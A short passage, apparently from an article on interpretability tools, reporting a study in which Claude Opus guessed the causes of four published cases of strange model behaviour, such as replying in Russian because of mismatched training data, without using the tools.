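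Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to a question in English because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause or giving it the tool, and it could guess the cause in all four cases.
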